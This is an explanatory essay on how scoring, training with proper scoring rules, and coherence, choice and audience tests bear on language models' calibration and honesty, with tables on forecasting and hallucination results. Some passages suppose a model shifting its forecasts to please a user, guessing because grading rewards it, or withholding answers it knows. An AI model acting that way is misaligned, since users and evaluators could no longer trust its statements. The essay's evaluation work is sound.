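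Many AI tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues, argues that such grading is one reason language models continue to state falsehoods confidently. The paper recommends changing how the most influential tests are scored, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the existing tests still rewarding guesses.

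One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a chance p of being right, it should expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is above k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9, it is 90%.

If the instructions state the penalty, an evaluator can check whether the model changes its behaviour when the threshold changes. Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, proposes this kind of "behavioral calibration" in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The check doesn't require the model to state a probability, so it works for ordinary answers as well as forecasts.

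### Training models on proper scoring rules

Developers can also use a proper scoring rule as the reward when they train a model, which might seem to train it to be honest. The calibration gains that Turtel and colleagues reported came from an experiment of this kind, published in August 2026. They trained a separate copy of gpt-oss-120b with each of five rules and kept the questions, news summaries and number of training steps the same. The questions had horizons of 7 to 90 days.

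For each question, the model wrote eight lines of reasoning, each ending in a forecast. Training then made the model more likely to give forecasts that scored better than the average of the eight, and less likely to give those that scored worse. Suppose there were only two forecasts, 60% and 80%. Under the Brier rule, the 80% forecast beats the average by 0.06 if the event happens, and the 60% forecast beats it by 0.14 if it doesn't. If such events happen 70% of the time, these effects cancel out, because 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14. Training then favours neither forecast, as it should, because both are off by 10 points.

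Under the logarithmic rule, the effects cancel when such events happen about 71% of the time. Both rules reward the true probability most, but they rank wrong forecasts slightly differently, so with limited training they can produce different forecasters.

The other three rules were the spherical rule and two "beta" rules. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The results below are for the 965 test questions. The last column gives the chance that a question that settled Yes had a higher forecast than one that settled No.

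| Reward used in training | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 72% |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 74% |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 75% |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 74% |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 74% |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 74% |

Always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.204, so training raised the model's skill from 0.09 to between 0.15 and 0.19. The differences between the rules are much less certain. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the two best-known rules, the logarithmic rule had the better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, although the Brier rule had done better in the main experiment. The runs' calibration errors also overlapped, at 0.031 to 0.063 for the logarithmic rule and 0.059 to 0.073 for the Brier rule.

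None of this shows that training made the model more honest. The reward depended only on the final probability and the outcome, and nobody compared the forecast with what the model had believed. The model may have become better at judging evidence, or it may have learned a general correction to its numbers. Only 27% of the training questions settled Yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original. Lowering every forecast would also have helped on the test questions, where Yes was about as rare, but it would make forecasts worse on a set where most questions settle Yes.

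### Testing whether forecasts are coherent

Scores against outcomes can't measure honesty, so an evaluator has to compare a forecaster's statements with something else the forecaster says or does. One way is to ask logically related questions. If exactly one of two candidates must win and a model gives each a 60% chance, the two forecasts contradict each other. A trader could sell the model a bet on each candidate for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out only $1.

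Incoherence also guarantees a worse score. The two 60% forecasts average a Brier score of 0.26 whoever wins, while two 50% forecasts would average 0.25. In separate work from 2024, Paleka and colleagues built an automatic test on this principle that generates related questions and measures how much a trader could gain from the contradictions in a model's answers. They found that models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores.

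Evaluators can run a coherence test without waiting for outcomes, so they can use it on forecasts for 2030 or later. But it mainly tests reasoning. An honest forecaster can fail it by making an arithmetic mistake, while moving 20 points from one candidate's chances to the other's is dishonest but creates no contradiction. The weather forecaster who said 20% every day would also pass most coherence tests.

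Results for people fit this interpretation. *How generalizable is good judgment?* reports that superforecasters matched or beat less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on tests of coherence and "consistency". Consistency here meant judging similar cases similarly, not reporting one's real beliefs. The study suggests that coherence is associated with good judgement, but it doesn't show that superforecasters are more honest.

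### Comparing forecasts with choices

Another test is whether a forecaster acts on the probabilities they state. Someone who says an event has an 80% chance should usually be willing to pay 70 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it happens. If they refuse, they may not believe the 80%, but they may also dislike risk or gambling.

Bets are less informative for language models, which have no money to lose. A model's answer to a hypothetical bet can match its earlier forecast even if neither reflects its judgement. Choices within a real task are better evidence. Suppose an AI agent gives its code a 95% chance of being correct. Another check would cost $1, and a missed bug would cost $50. The expected loss from skipping the check is $2.50, so the agent should run it. If it understands the costs and still skips the check, it is acting as though its code had more than a 98% chance of being correct.

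Even then, a mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because the agent may have ignored the costs or misunderstood the question. GPT-5.2's contradictory answers on KalshiBench, for instance, probably came from misreading which probability to report.

### Changing the wording or the audience

An evaluator can also ask for the same forecast in different ways. The probabilities a model gives for a government falling and for it surviving should add up to 100%. Its forecast for a start-up's success should be the same whether the user claims to be the founder or a sceptical investor. If it gives the founder 55% and the investor 40%, at least one figure differs from the one it would give a neutral user.

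This test works only if the details about the audience carry no information about the event. A founder who mentions signing a large customer, for example, gives the model a good reason to raise its forecast. The test also can't detect a distortion that applies to everyone, so The Weather Channel, which avoided forecasts of 50% for all its users, would have passed.

Random variation makes these comparisons harder. Turtel and colleagues took five forecasts on each question, and using the median improved the original model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179. That improvement implies that repeated forecasts on the same question typically differed from their average by roughly 10 percentage points. With that much variation, if an evaluator collects 50 forecasts for each of two audiences, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 2 points, so a 5-point shift would be fairly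 clear but a 2-point shift could easily be chance.

### Whether a model has one belief to report

This variation also raises a problem for Murphy's definition of consistency, which requires a judgement that the forecast can match. A language model may give 60% on one attempt and 75% on the next with the same information. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday, with instructions to give the date only if known. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, all of them wrong. Even without the right date, an evaluator could tell that at least two of the answers were wrong and that the model probably shouldn't have answered.

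People's judgements vary as well, but a person can usually remember what they thought before speaking. A language model may form its forecast only while writing out its reasoning, so there may be no earlier judgement for it to misreport. Researchers can sometimes estimate from a model's internal activity whether it will answer correctly, but this shows what information the model contains, which may differ from what it believes.

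A workable substitute is the average forecast that a model gives across many neutral wordings, with the same information and the same amount of reasoning. An evaluator can then check whether the model's forecasts move away from that average when there is a reason to please, alarm or mislead someone. This test wouldn't settle whether the model has beliefs, and it would miss a model that distorted its neutral answers too. But it would detect the distortion that users most need to know about, without treating ordinary miscalibration as lying.

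### How developers report abstention and hallucination

Developers often present abstention as a sign of a trustworthy model. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes abstaining as part of humility, one of the company's values. The summary reports two models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
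| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it leads only if wrong answers carry almost no penalty. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each one would put gpt-5-thinking-mini first. gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini. But with a penalty of one point per error, both models would have scored higher by answering nothing.

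These figures are good evidence that gpt-5-thinking-mini makes fewer false statements on this test. They are weaker evidence of honesty, because they don't show whether the model could have answered the questions it declined. A model can get an error rate of zero by refusing every question, much as a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by always stating the base rate.

Hallucination rates also depend heavily on the questions. OpenAI published rates for seven models, including several versions of GPT-5, on three sets of prompts, with web browsing turned off.

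| Prompt set | Lowest rate among the seven models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 37.7% |

Each model's hallucination rate was about 3 to 16 times as high on FActScore as on LongFact-Concepts. A developer could make the same model look very reliable or fairly unreliable by reporting only one of these sets. Naming the sets, as OpenAI does, lets readers look up where the questions came from. A hallucination rate from an unnamed set can't be compared with another developer's figure, for the same reasons that a Brier score from an unknown set of questions can't be.

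To use abstention as evidence of honesty, a developer would also need to report what the model was told about the penalty for errors and how well it does when it has to answer the questions it declined. Suppose the model is told to answer only if it is at least 75% confident, and it declines 200 questions. Declining was reasonable if it gets 40 of them right when told to guess, but if it gets 170 right, or 85%, it was either underconfident or withholding answers it knew. Repeating the test with different audiences could help tell these apart, since underconfidence should appear with all of them.
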